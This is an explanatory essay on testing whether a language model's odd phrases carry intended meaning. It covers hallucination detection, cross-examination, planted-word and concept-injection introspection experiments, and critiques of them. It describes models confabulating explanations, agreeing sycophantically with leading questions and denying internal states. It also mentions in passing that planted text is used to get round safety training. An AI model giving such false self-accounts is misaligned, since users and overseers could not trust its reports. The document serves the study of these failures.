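Hewitt and colleagues were surprised to find what they call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that have the same effect on models. In an early experiment, they asked the model for ten synonyms of the word they had trained to produce one-sentence answers, and the list included "lack". When they asked Gemma for a "lack answer", the average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The effect carried over to Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

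The odd phrasing alone probably doesn't explain the shorter answers, because another of Gemma's proposed synonyms, "record", left the average at 42.8 sentences in the same kind of request. But the label "machine-only" depends on Hewitt and colleagues' judgment that "lack" has little to do with brevity. A person asked for a "lack answer" might well leave things out. Gemma's tiramisu recipe, which listed three ingredients and then said "Repeat", reads like a joke about leaving things out.

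Other odd synonyms may be left over from the training method. Hewitt and colleagues started four of the new words, including the word for using "like", from the embedding of "single". Asked for synonyms of the word for using "like", the model gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which closed more than 5% of the gap. These look like synonyms of the starting word, which the experimenters chose, so it would be a mistake to read them as clues to a private machine concept.

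The model's explanation of its synonyms was also false. It wrote that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and gave a pronunciation. Yet "lack", a synonym it based on this invented etymology, did shorten answers. A single reply about a word's meaning can thus contain both a useful clue and a confabulation. The substitution test can identify the clue, but it doesn't verify the rest of the explanation.

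Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found stranger words when they repeated the method with Mistral 7B. They trained a token, "~kidmode", to produce answers suitable for schoolchildren. When they asked the model what such answers were, it sometimes used the invented words "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It defined "poornessily" as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand.

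Park and colleagues offer a charitable analysis of "poornessily", in which "poor" means unadorned and the ending makes an adverb. They also suggest that the word may be a failed attempt to produce "~kidmode", a token that appeared in questions during training but almost never in answers. The model's explanation doesn't favour either account, because the conversation was already about simplicity. Asking a fresh instance for a "poornessily answer" would be more informative. If its answers became simpler, and those for similar nonsense words didn't, the word would have some connection with simplicity. Park and colleagues leave the invented words to future work.

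"~kidmode" had mixed results when combined with other words. In one example, asking for a "not ~kidmode" answer and then an "anti-~kidmode" one produced increasingly technical replies. But when Park and colleagues combined "~kidmode" with a word for short answers, it closed only 23% of its gap, compared with 69% on its own.

### When ten samples agree

An investigator can also measure how stable a meaning is when the model keeps changing its wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a method for factual questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one meaning. The simplest version of their measure uses only the share of answers, *p<sub>k</sub>*, in each group:

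$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Suppose an investigator stops the text after "Noddrift is" and samples ten endings. Eight describe people who agree to different versions of a plan, one describes boredom in meetings and one describes falling asleep at the wheel. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.23, or 0.64. If all ten endings were worded differently and the investigator counted each as a separate answer, the entropy would be 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Most of that higher figure would come from differences in wording.

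Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on older models such as LLaMA 2. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and ordinary entropy 0.691, where guessing would score 0.5. They were looking for errors they call "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next, not made-up explanations.

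Low semantic entropy doesn't establish that an answer is true, although *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false answers, says that it suggests "factual grounding". A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all ten samples and score zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't catch such consistent errors. As *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out, the measure depends only on the model's own output distribution, so it doesn't check answers against facts about the world. Its reliability as a warning sign is also in doubt, since *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) notes that small changes to a model can considerably alter the probabilities of its answers.

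Agreement isn't evidence of intention either, unless the investigator can rule out other reasons for it. Eight of the ten endings may match because anyone could guess the meaning from "nod" and "drift". If a fresh instance that sees only the word gives the same definition just as often, the agreement is weak evidence of what the model represented in the original conversation. A learned habit, such as always blaming small faults on goblins, can also produce low entropy.

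High entropy is also hard to interpret when the language is unusual. A line of verse may support several readings, so different paraphrases don't prove that it is meaningless. The grouping can also be wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service was launched. Deciding whether "the hush that outlives its own echo" implies "a silence that lasts" would be even harder, and the entropy of the sutra's glosses would depend on that decision.

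## What can follow-up questions show, and how should they be asked?

Most people who notice an odd phrase just ask the model what it meant, rather than sampling ten definitions. A model can explain a phrase persuasively whether or not the phrase expressed intended content, so an investigator needs questions that the model would probably answer differently in the two cases.

In an invented example, a model is reviewing a food bank's volunteer rota. Most volunteers are students, who come during term and stay away in the holidays. The model writes, "By March the rota had gone tidal." "Tidal" might refer to a regular cycle, to too many people arriving at once, or to a slow loss of helpers. It might also be a sampling accident.

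### Why "What did you mean?" is weak evidence

The model reads the follow-up question along with the rest of the conversation, including the attendance figures and the word "tidal". It can work out from these that tides come and go on a schedule, and reply that it meant a regular cycle. Anyone at the food bank could reach the same interpretation by reading the same page, so the reply doesn't show that the model represented a cycle before it wrote the word.

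"What did you mean?" also presupposes that there was a meaning. People rarely answer "nothing", and a model that learned from human conversations is likely to supply a meaning too. An experiment on references illustrates how much a request can affect the answer. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models questions about academic topics, with and without a request for references. The 3,030 answers without a request contained no formal citations. With a request, the models produced 69,557 citations, and depending on the model, 11–57% of them failed Naser's check against three databases of publications. The lack of citations without a request is unsurprising, but it means that every invented reference in the study came in response to a request that assumed the model had references to give.

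### Five kinds of question

| Kind | Example | What the answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "What did you mean by 'tidal'?" | The model can find a meaning that fits |
| Neutral | "Was there a reason for 'tidal', or would another word have done as well?" | Whether the model still claims a meaning when it has an easy way to decline |
| Forced choice | "Does 'tidal' mean a regular cycle, too many people at once, a slow decline or nothing in particular?" | Which of the listed meanings the model prefers |
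| Predictive | "Here are six other rotas. Which of them have gone tidal?" | Whether the model can apply the phrase consistently |
| Indirect | "Should the food bank try to prevent the gaps or plan around them?" | Whether the model's view of the rota fits the supposed meaning |

Forced-choice answers are easy to count, but the options can supply a meaning that the model would not have produced on its own. Adding a "nothing in particular" option helps only if the model will sometimes choose it.

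A predictive question is harder to answer with fluent talk alone. If the model has explained "tidal" as a regular cycle, it should apply the word to a rota that fills up every weekend but not to one that has been shrinking for a year. Even a perfect score would show only that the model has a usable meaning for the word when it answers, because it could have formed that meaning by reading its own earlier sentence.

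The indirect question doesn't mention the phrase. People can't prevent tides, so a model that represented the gaps as a tide might recommend planning around the gaps. But the attendance figures could lead to the same advice. The investigator should also ask the question in a copy of the conversation where "uneven" replaces "tidal". If the advice is the same, it probably came from the figures.

### Who wrote the book that doesn't exist?

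Researchers have mostly tested these methods on factual claims, because they can check the answers. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, took the idea of indirect questions from police interviewing. Detectives learn to interview witnesses separately and ask open questions, because three witnesses who independently describe the same object are more convincing than three who say yes to "Was the suspect holding a gun?"

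Agrawal and colleagues asked six models for five works on each of 200 computer science topics, or 1,000 titles per model. They counted a work as real if a web search found its exact title. When four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, each agreed with the search on at least 99. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other models invented more.

For the direct test, Agrawal and colleagues asked the model ten times whether a title existed and used the share of yes answers as the title's score. For the indirect test, they asked in three separate conversations who the authors were, then had the same model estimate how much the three lists of names overlapped. With GPT-4, a randomly chosen real title scored higher than a randomly chosen invented one about 88% of the time on the indirect test and 89% on the best direct test. The indirect test did better than the direct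 tests with ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Neither approach worked well with the weaker models.

Some invented titles passed the indirect test because they suggested an author. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three conversations it named Hillier and Lieberman as the authors, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Similarly, a model might explain "tidal" as a regular cycle in three separate conversations because the word suggests one.

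*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) looked for errors by comparing a model's text with other versions the model wrote, without asking it about its claims. GPT-3 wrote 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then 20 new versions of each. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences in the original passages. In the best-scoring version of the method, ChatGPT judged whether each new passage supported the original sentence. This scored 93.4 out of 100 at finding sentences with errors, on a measure where random guessing would score 73.0. Using GPT-3's own token probabilities scored at most 87.5. The equivalent for the rota would be to have the model write its review many times from the same figures and count how often it describes a cycle.

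### Cross-examination

Follow-up questions can also expose contradictions within a single conversation. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one model, the examiner, question another about a claim. The two could be copies of the same model, and the examiner could ask follow-up questions before judging the claim. In one example, the examined model's claim is that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. Its answer to the examiner's question about who the god of marriage is, however, is Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejects the claim.

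Asking ChatGPT if it was sure of its claims exposed only 18–36% of the false ones, depending on the set of questions. Cross-examination by another copy of ChatGPT, with a majority vote over three examinations, exposed more than 75% on each set, and over 80% of the claims it rejected were false. GPT-3 caught noticeably fewer of its own false claims when the cross-examination left out follow-up questions.

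Cohen and colleagues also read 96 examinations. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the other model had given further false answers. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices instead of six, and repeated the error with an explanation when the examiner asked. If false answers are consistent with each other, the examiner has no contradiction to find.

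This is a serious problem for questions about odd phrases. A model that makes a mistake about Greek gods often has correct information that can contradict the mistake. But it probably has no stored information about what it means for a rota to have "gone tidal", so its first answer can become the standard for later ones. A long, consistent interview about "tidal" may therefore show only that the model can keep to an interpretation.

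### What has replaced these methods

The models in the three studies are long out of date, but the studies' methods are still in use. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) includes SelfCheckGPT among the detectors it tests. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes successors that reword the question as well as resample the answer, some of which compare answers from different models.

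Naser measured how well repetition across runs and agreement between models predict that a reference is real. Citations that a model produced in only one of three runs matched a real publication 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two runs. Agreement between models made a larger difference. Only 16.5% of titles from a single model matched a publication, compared with 95.6% of those from three or more.

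These differences may be somewhat exaggerated. More than half of the citations that Naser counted as invented were close matches to real publications, and a second check of 75 matches of this quality confirmed 71. A real paper with a slightly garbled title could therefore count as both unrepeated and invented. Even so, repetition was probably a useful sign that a citation was real, because real papers leave traces in the training data that can lead different runs to the same title.

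There is now less need to question a model about the references it gives, because software can check them. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that looks up each reference in an index of publications. It cites an audit of biomedical papers in which the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. But no index records what a model meant by "tidal", so an investigator who asks follow-up questions about the word has to know what besides an intended meaning could make the answers agree.

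### Agreement about things that don't exist

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected errors that open models repeated in all 15 samples. Semantic entropy detected these errors about as well as guessing would. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent ones. Comparing different models helped, because they seldom shared these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

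Different models agree about invented material much more often than guessing would produce. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models from four families write 8,840 multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 subjects. One question asks which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", which doesn't exist. The model that wrote each question also marked one of the four options as correct. All 13 models then received the questions in new conversations, with the options in random order. When a model answered, it chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

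In a second version, the model wrote a paragraph about its made-up concept and then a question that the paragraph answered. The models that were given these questions chose the marked option 86% of the time, even though they never saw the paragraphs.

Some of this agreement comes from clues in the questions. In the second version, the marked option was often the longest of the four. Zhou and colleagues tried to answer 340 of the questions themselves and got 35% right in the first version and 55% in the second. But none of the simple rules they tested explained the models' higher scores, and some agreement remained when GPT models had to answer without options.

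Zhou and colleagues think overlapping training data is the main cause. The models seem to extend similar training in similar ways. They can't simply have memorised the answers, since web searches found nothing relevant for over 90% of the concepts. GPT-NeoX, an older 20-billion-parameter model trained on far less text, did little better than chance.

If a fresh instance also explains "tidal" as meaning a regular cycle, the match may be due only to training on similar text. A model from another company is a better check than a second copy of the same model, but it isn't fully independent.

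Zhou and colleagues also found signs that models go along with what a question presupposes. They added a fifth option stating that the question had no answer because the concept did not exist. For questions based on a fictional paragraph, models chose this option much less often than they recognised the paragraph as fictional when asked directly. The comparison isn't exact, because the models saw the paragraph in one test and only the question in the other. But it gives investigators a reason to use separate conversations to ask whether a phrase means anything and to ask what it means.

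### A protocol for testing a phrase

The following steps combine the controls from these studies and adapt them to odd wording:

1. Save the exact conversation up to and including the phrase, with the model version, any standing instructions and the sampling settings. A summary isn't enough, because nobody knows in advance which detail led to the word.

2. Start a new branch from the saved text for each question. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of 950 conversations, finds that the rate of false claims depends on how far a conversation has gone, and notes that early errors can propagate. If the model has already explained "tidal" as a cycle, its next answer will probably build on that.

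3. Vary the wording of each question, and ask each version several times. Agrawal and colleagues used three versions of their direct question, because some chatbots favour yes or no depending on the phrasing. A meaning that appears with only one wording probably comes from the wording.

4. Ask fresh instances about the sentence alone. Then give another model the whole conversation as a document and ask it what the writer meant. If it explains "tidal" equally well, the original model's answer needs nothing beyond careful reading.

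5. Substitute planted phrases. In copies of the conversation, replace "tidal" in the model's own reply with other unexpected words, such as "woollen" or "brass", and ask the same questions. The planted phrases should be about as unusual and as graceful as the real ones, or the model may disown them just because they are clumsy. Odd phrases that the same model wrote in unrelated conversations are a good source.

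6. Fix the scoring before collecting any answers. An answer might count as a success if it commits to one meaning and then sorts at least five of six new rotas accordingly. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) sets this kind of threshold for factual answers, where at least 18 of 20 samples must pass. Without a rule, an investigator who likes the phrase can find a reason to accept almost any answer.

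7. Have someone judge the answers blind, in random order, without knowing which phrases the experimenter planted or which answers came from fresh instances.

An investigator who has time for only one control should use planted phrases, because they show how often the model gives a persuasive explanation for words it did not choose. Experiments on whether models can recognise planted words measure something different, since a model might fail to recognise a word and also be unable to explain it.

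### A worked example

All the counts here are invented. Suppose an investigator tests 20 of a model's own odd phrases and 20 planted ones. The model gives a confident, coherent meaning for 16 of its own phrases and for 14 of the planted ones. Bayes' rule shows how much such an answer (*A*) should change the odds that a phrase expressed intended content (*H*):

$$\frac{P(H\mid A)}{P(\text{not }H\mid A)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(A\mid H)}{P(A\mid\text{not }H)}$$

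The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the model's own phrases stand in for *H* and the planted ones for not *H*, the ratio is 0.80/0.70, or about 1.14. An investigator who started with an even chance that "tidal" expressed intended content should raise that to only about 53%. A confident explanation barely changes the estimate because the model would probably have given one even if "tidal" had not expressed intended content.

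If the model had explained only 4 of the 20 planted phrases, the ratio would be 0.80/0.20, or 4, and the 50% chance would rise to 80%. The model's answers about its own phrases are the same in both cases, so we need the planted phrases to judge how strong that evidence is.

Failing to explain a phrase is also evidence. It would lower a 50% chance to 40% in the first case and to 20% in the second.

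The most doubtful of the calculation's assumptions is that all 20 of the model's own phrases expressed intended content. The counts measure only how well explanations separate the model's own phrases from planted ones. Some of its own phrases may be habits, like OpenAI's goblins, and a model may explain a habit as confidently as anything else. If it does, a ratio of 4 doesn't help distinguish habits from intended content.

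The planted phrases also have to resemble phrases that the model wrote without intended content. They resemble sampling accidents reasonably well, since neither depends much on what the model represented. They are less like habitual phrases, which the model was likely to produce.

The starting probability also matters. If only one odd phrase in ten expresses intended content, a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the probability from 10% to about 31%.

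Twenty phrases of each kind is also a small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95% range for the ratio of 4 is about 1.6 to 9.9, which would raise a 50% probability to between 62% and 91%. For the ratio of 1.14, the range is about 0.8 to 1.6, so the explanations might not be evidence for intended content at all.

Two answers from the same model about the same text aren't independent, because whatever led the model to its first interpretation will usually lead it there again. The investigator therefore can't multiply the likelihood ratio by itself each time the model repeats its explanation. Two results with a ratio of 4 would raise an even chance to 94% only if they were independent.

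### Leading questions and agreeable models

A question like "So 'tidal' means the volunteers felt overwhelmed?" invites the model to agree with an interpretation. Training on human ratings can encourage agreement, since people often prefer answers that support what they have said, so the model may accept the suggested meaning for nearly every phrase. If it accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions about its own phrases and 18 of the 20 about planted ones, the ratio of the two acceptance rates would be about 1.06, and an even chance would rise to just over 51%.

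Asking leading questions about only one group is worse. An investigator who has discussed "tidal" with the model for an hour may have given it many hints about the word's meaning, whereas the planted phrases get one neutral question each. If the model succeeded on 19 of 20 of its own phrases and 4 of 20 planted ones, the apparent ratio would be 4.75, enough to raise an even chance to 83%, but much of that increase could come from the hints.

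Sceptical questions can distort the result in the other direction. If the user asks, "That was just a random word, wasn't it?", an agreeable model may say yes even if the word did express intended content, so its denial is no more reliable than its earlier explanation.

An investigator can test whether a model is just agreeing with suggestions by proposing incompatible meanings in separate branches of the conversation. For example, the investigator could propose a regular cycle in ten branches and a slow decline in ten others. If the model agrees nine times in each group, its answers are following the suggestions. If it accepts the cycle nine times and rejects the decline nine times, agreeableness is a poor explanation. The attendance figures might still account for the difference, so the investigator should put both suggestions to another model that has read the same conversation.

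## Can a model tell the words it meant from words put in its mouth?

Planted phrases show how often a model can explain a word it didn't choose. Researchers have also used them to test whether a model detects that it didn't choose the word. If it does, its answer to "Did you mean that?" depends on more than how easily it can explain the word.

### Planting "bread"

Some services let users write part of the model's side of a conversation. Lindsey used this feature to test nine Claude models, all since superseded, in four steps:

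1. He gave the model an ordinary sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind.
2. He didn't let the model answer, but planted a random word such as "bread" as its reply.
3. He asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model usually said it was an accident.
4. He repeated the exchange with exactly the same text, but added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model processed the sentence. The model then said more often that it had meant the word.

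The fourth step is an example of concept injection. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for 100 other words. The remainder should represent bread in particular, although he concedes that it may carry other meanings. The technique lets an investigator change a model's internal state without changing any words in the conversation.

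When the model accepted the planted word, it also made up a reason for having said it. In one of Lindsey's two published examples, the reason was plausible and the model stated it confidently. In the other, the "bread" example, the reason was so strange that the model backed away from it. In both cases, the word was there because the experimenter had planted it. A model's "yes" can therefore depend on its earlier state even when the explanation that follows is a confabulation.

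Lindsey tested 50 random pairs of sentences and words. He used Claude Sonnet 4 to measure the apology rate, the share of replies in which the model called the word an accident or otherwise disowned it. He compared trials with no injection, trials in which he injected the concept matching the planted word, and trials in which he injected a different one. The matching concept reduced apologies, and the comparison with other concepts showed that this was not just a result of disturbing the network.

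He also injected the matching concept later, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, but this did not have a similar effect. The concept had to be present before the planted word. The model could still copy out the original sentence during injection, which suggests that the injected concept had not simply overwritten the text.

The effect was strongest when Lindsey injected the concept slightly more than halfway through the model's layers. Injecting it about two-thirds of the way through worked best in his other tests but was ineffective here, so he suspects that different tasks use different mechanisms. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions in apologies, and many of the other models showed smaller ones.

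Lindsey's interpretation is that the model checks the word against what it had been about to say. The injection may instead have made the sentence about the painting seem connected with bread, so that "bread" became a reasonable answer to it. The copying test doesn't exclude this, because a model can reproduce a sentence correctly while associating it with something new. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities, from working out the likely answer again from the text to consulting a stored prediction. Under any of these explanations, the model's answer depended on activations from before the word appeared.

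### What the model can look back at

A model can use those earlier activations through its attention heads, the parts of the network that draw on the processing of previous tokens when the model processes a new one. The activations just before "bread" carried a prediction of the next word. When the user later asks about the word, attention heads could compare it with that prediction and detect a mismatch. Lindsey suggests a mechanism of this kind and adds that it would be useful in ordinary conversations, because people often plant text to get round a model's safety training.

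However, the model keeps no separate record of having chosen a word. Its activations depend on the text so far, so identical text produces the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, whether the model sampled the word or someone inserted it. When sampling picked "arithmetic" with a probability of 2%, the random number left no trace except the word itself. Another copy of the model, given the whole conversation in the same format, could judge equally well whether "arithmetic" was intended.

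Bayes' rule shows how well anyone could identify the source of a single word *w* from such evidence. Let *p*(*w*) be the probability that the model gave the word, and *q*(*w*) the probability that the person planting words would choose it:

$$\frac{P(\text{sampled}\mid w)}{P(\text{planted}\mid w)}=\frac{P(\text{sampled})}{P(\text{planted})}\times\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Suppose the experimenter picks at random from a list of 50 words, so *q*(*w*) is 2% for each. If the model gave "bread" a probability of one in 100,000, the last fraction is 1/2,000, and the word is almost certainly planted. If it gave "arithmetic" a probability of 2%, the fraction is 1, and the word is no evidence either way. If it gave "memories" a probability of 50%, the fraction is 25. A model that started from an even chance and reasoned perfectly would then be 96% confident that "memories" was its own word, even if the experimenter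 had planted it.

A question can therefore reveal at most whether the model's earlier state favoured the word. That is still useful to someone asking about "tidal" in the food bank's review. Nobody planted that word, but the model may have sampled it by accident, and a model that could check the word against its earlier prediction might be able to report this. The same check couldn't separate intended content from habit. If training has led a model to mention goblins often, the model presumably gives "goblin" a high probability, so it would find no mismatch and might say that it meant the word.

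Removing a reasoning trace can make even this limited comparison misleading. Suppose the model's trace likened the students to a tide, which made the word "tidal" likely in its answer. If the service deletes the trace before the user's next question, the model processes its earlier answer in a context that never mentioned tides. It may then give "tidal" a very low probability and call an intended word an accident. Keeping the trace avoids this problem, but then the model can find the tide image by reading the trace, as any other reader could.

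### When does an answer count as introspection?

Lindsey sets out four criteria that a model's description of its own state has to meet.

| Criterion | Requirement | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | A model claims to know something it doesn't |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state were different | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because it learned to say so in training |
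| Internality | The state affects the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written | A model infers from its own strange replies that someone has manipulated it |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state as a state of its own before or while describing it | Stimulation makes a model likely to say "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with that word |

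The planted-word experiment provides good evidence of grounding, because the answers changed with the injected concept. It also supports internality, because the text stayed the same. Accuracy is less clear, because it depends on what "I meant to say bread" means. The injection made the claim true if it means that bread was represented before the reply, but the claim was false if it means that the model produced the word.

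Lindsey doesn't claim to have demonstrated the fourth criterion directly. He looked for indirect evidence by testing whether the model could recognise that something unusual was happening before it named the concept. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. A reply counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the injected word, and identified it correctly.

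Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best combination of layer and strength. This estimate is favourable because Lindsey picked that combination after trying many. None of the publicly available models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, though with this result the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3%.

One of the failures resembles the odd phrases that users notice. When Lindsey injected the concept of oceans into the model's activations, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The ocean metaphor came from the injected concept, so a user who saw a similar metaphor and accepted the model's denial would be wrong about its source.

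The model also did much worse without the explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. People who ask about an odd phrase don't normally tell the model what kind of internal event to look for, so their results may be closer to this one than to the result with the explanation.

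### Does the injection just push the model towards "yes"?

Adding a pattern to the activations may make a model more willing to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same concepts while asking questions whose answer is obviously no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often.

Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, objects that counting answers can miss a push toward "yes" that affects every question equally. The probability of "yes" depends on the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". Suppose an injection adds 3 to this difference for every question. If an absurd question starts at −8, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.03% to 0.7%, so the model still almost always says "no". If the question about injected thoughts starts at −2, the probability rises from 12% to 73%. The model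 would seem to detect injections even though both questions received the same push.

In *Detecting the Disturbance* (earlier titled *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*), Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured the scores directly in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They asked whether the model had detected a thought injected into a particular sentence. Its apparent detection was entirely a general push towards "yes". With a strong injection in the earliest layer, the score gap moved towards "yes" in 97.3% of trials, but on average it rose by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 for factual questions whose answer was "no". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999.

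Sridharan extended the comparison to 14 open models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. On average, injection moved answers to the question about injected thoughts only 0.013 further towards "yes" than answers to the factual questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the effect varied widely between models. It was 4.14 in one small Qwen model and −2.83 in a larger one.

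According to Sridharan, much of this variation depends on how confident a model was initially. Injection tends to pull strong preferences towards uncertainty, so a confident "no" moves towards "yes" and vice versa. To test this, Sridharan reversed the questions, asking, for example, whether the Earth is round. Several models became less inclined to say "yes", which a general push towards "yes" cannot explain. The reversed question about injection, which asked whether this was a control trial, gave inconsistent results that Sridharan could not fully explain.

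Sridharan also injected one concept while asking about another. A model that can recognise an injected thought about oceans should say "yes" to a question about oceans more readily when the injected pattern is for oceans than when it is for masquerades. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference. Naming the right concept in an open-ended answer is also weak evidence if the injection continues while the model writes, because once the model has said "yes", the active pattern makes "oceans" a likely next word. Sridharan calls this effect concept leakage.

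These are serious objections to the test of injected thoughts, at least in open models, but they have less force against the planted-word experiment. In that experiment, Lindsey injected the concept only while the model processed the sentence, and compared concepts that matched the planted word with concepts that didn't. A general disturbance should have reduced apologies in both cases. Sridharan accepts that models sometimes use earlier representations to judge whether a planted reply was theirs, but disputes whether the open models' reports meet the criteria of internality and metacognitive representation.

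### Tests that a bias towards "yes" can't pass

Some experiments avoid the problem by asking where an injection occurred. In a second test, Hahami and colleagues gave Llama ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which it was. Llama was right in up to 88% of trials, compared with 10% by chance. When they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, it identified the stronger injection in up to 83% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. A general tendency to say "yes" can't help with either task. But Llama could do both tasks only when the injection was in the early layers, apparently because the signal from a later injection faded before the model had turned it into an answer.

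In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Qwen model with about 32 billion parameters could detect a concept they had injected into an earlier part of the conversation. One of the researchers explained in a reply to Sridharan that they switch the injection off before the model starts its answer. Concept leakage therefore can't explain a correct answer as it might if the pattern were still active. The test is also closer to asking a model about an odd phrase, because both concern a past state.

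By default, the Qwen model detected only 0.3% of injections. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, the figure rose to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6 percentage points. They also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. Its answers carried 0.61 bits of information about the concept without the document and 1.05 bits with it. Perfect answers would carry about 3.17 bits if the nine concepts were equally common, so the model could often narrow down the possibilities but was far from reliable.

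Researchers found signs of detection in the middle layers even when the model denied that anything had happened. The signs weakened in the final layers, which determine the output. A model's denial may therefore reflect how it has learned to answer questions about itself, even if the relevant information is present in its activations.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments on Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests from the model's activations raised detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Training that discourages certain kinds of answer thus seems to make models deny injections they could otherwise report.

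Training also makes the reports better at distinguishing trials with an injected thought from trials without one. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, its answers reported a thought in about 42% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one. The researchers traced the change through the published training stages of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B. False alarms fell to almost zero after a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on the preferred answers alone didn't have the same effect, so the contrast between the two answers seems to matter.

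The researchers also challenge the idea that some patterns just happen to point towards "yes". If there were one such direction, adding the difference between two concepts might trigger detection, but subtracting it should not. For 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts they tried, adding and subtracting the difference both triggered detection, which counts against a single "yes" direction. The result is weaker evidence against Sridharan's explanation, because a disturbance in either direction could make a model less sure of "no".

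The mechanism they describe also starts from a default "no". Some components in Gemma, which they call gates, promote that answer. Other components respond to the injection and suppress the gates, which makes the model more likely to report it. Largely separate mechanisms in later layers identify the injected concept. A model could therefore be right that something unusual had happened but wrong about what it was. Similarly, it might correctly deny that it meant a planted word, then give a false account of what it had meant to say.

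The newest of these tests also doesn't use another language model to judge the answers. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed three open models ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The models had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". Zou and colleagues considered only the first token of the answer, so a model could not use its own earlier words as a clue.

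| Model | Correct location when there was an injection | Correct "none" when there was not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10% in the first column. Injecting random patterns of the same size as the concept patterns left accuracy below 10%, so the strength of the disturbance can't explain the results. Accuracy also stayed low when Zou and colleagues put the concept words into the text without injecting anything, so the models were responding to a change in their activations rather than to a word that looked out of place.

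The averages are somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues selected the 300 concepts that were easiest to locate in a preliminary test. Performance also depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads that influence the answer. One group, which they call gate heads, affects whether the model reports any position. The other, one or two router heads in each model, affects which position it reports. To separate these roles, they copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The model usually reported the position from the router heads' run. When they restored the gate heads to their undisturbed state, the model reported positions less often,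 even though the router heads still carried the location.

Critics could still describe all this as anomaly detection. Zou and colleagues accept the description but don't think it rules out introspection. They count a model that detects an internal change as introspecting if its report depends on that change by an internal route and the change doesn't simply push the model towards a particular answer. A stricter view would also require the model to represent its state as its own. Even on the looser view, knowing which token is affected is much less than knowing what idea led to a phrase.

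### Recognising a planted passage

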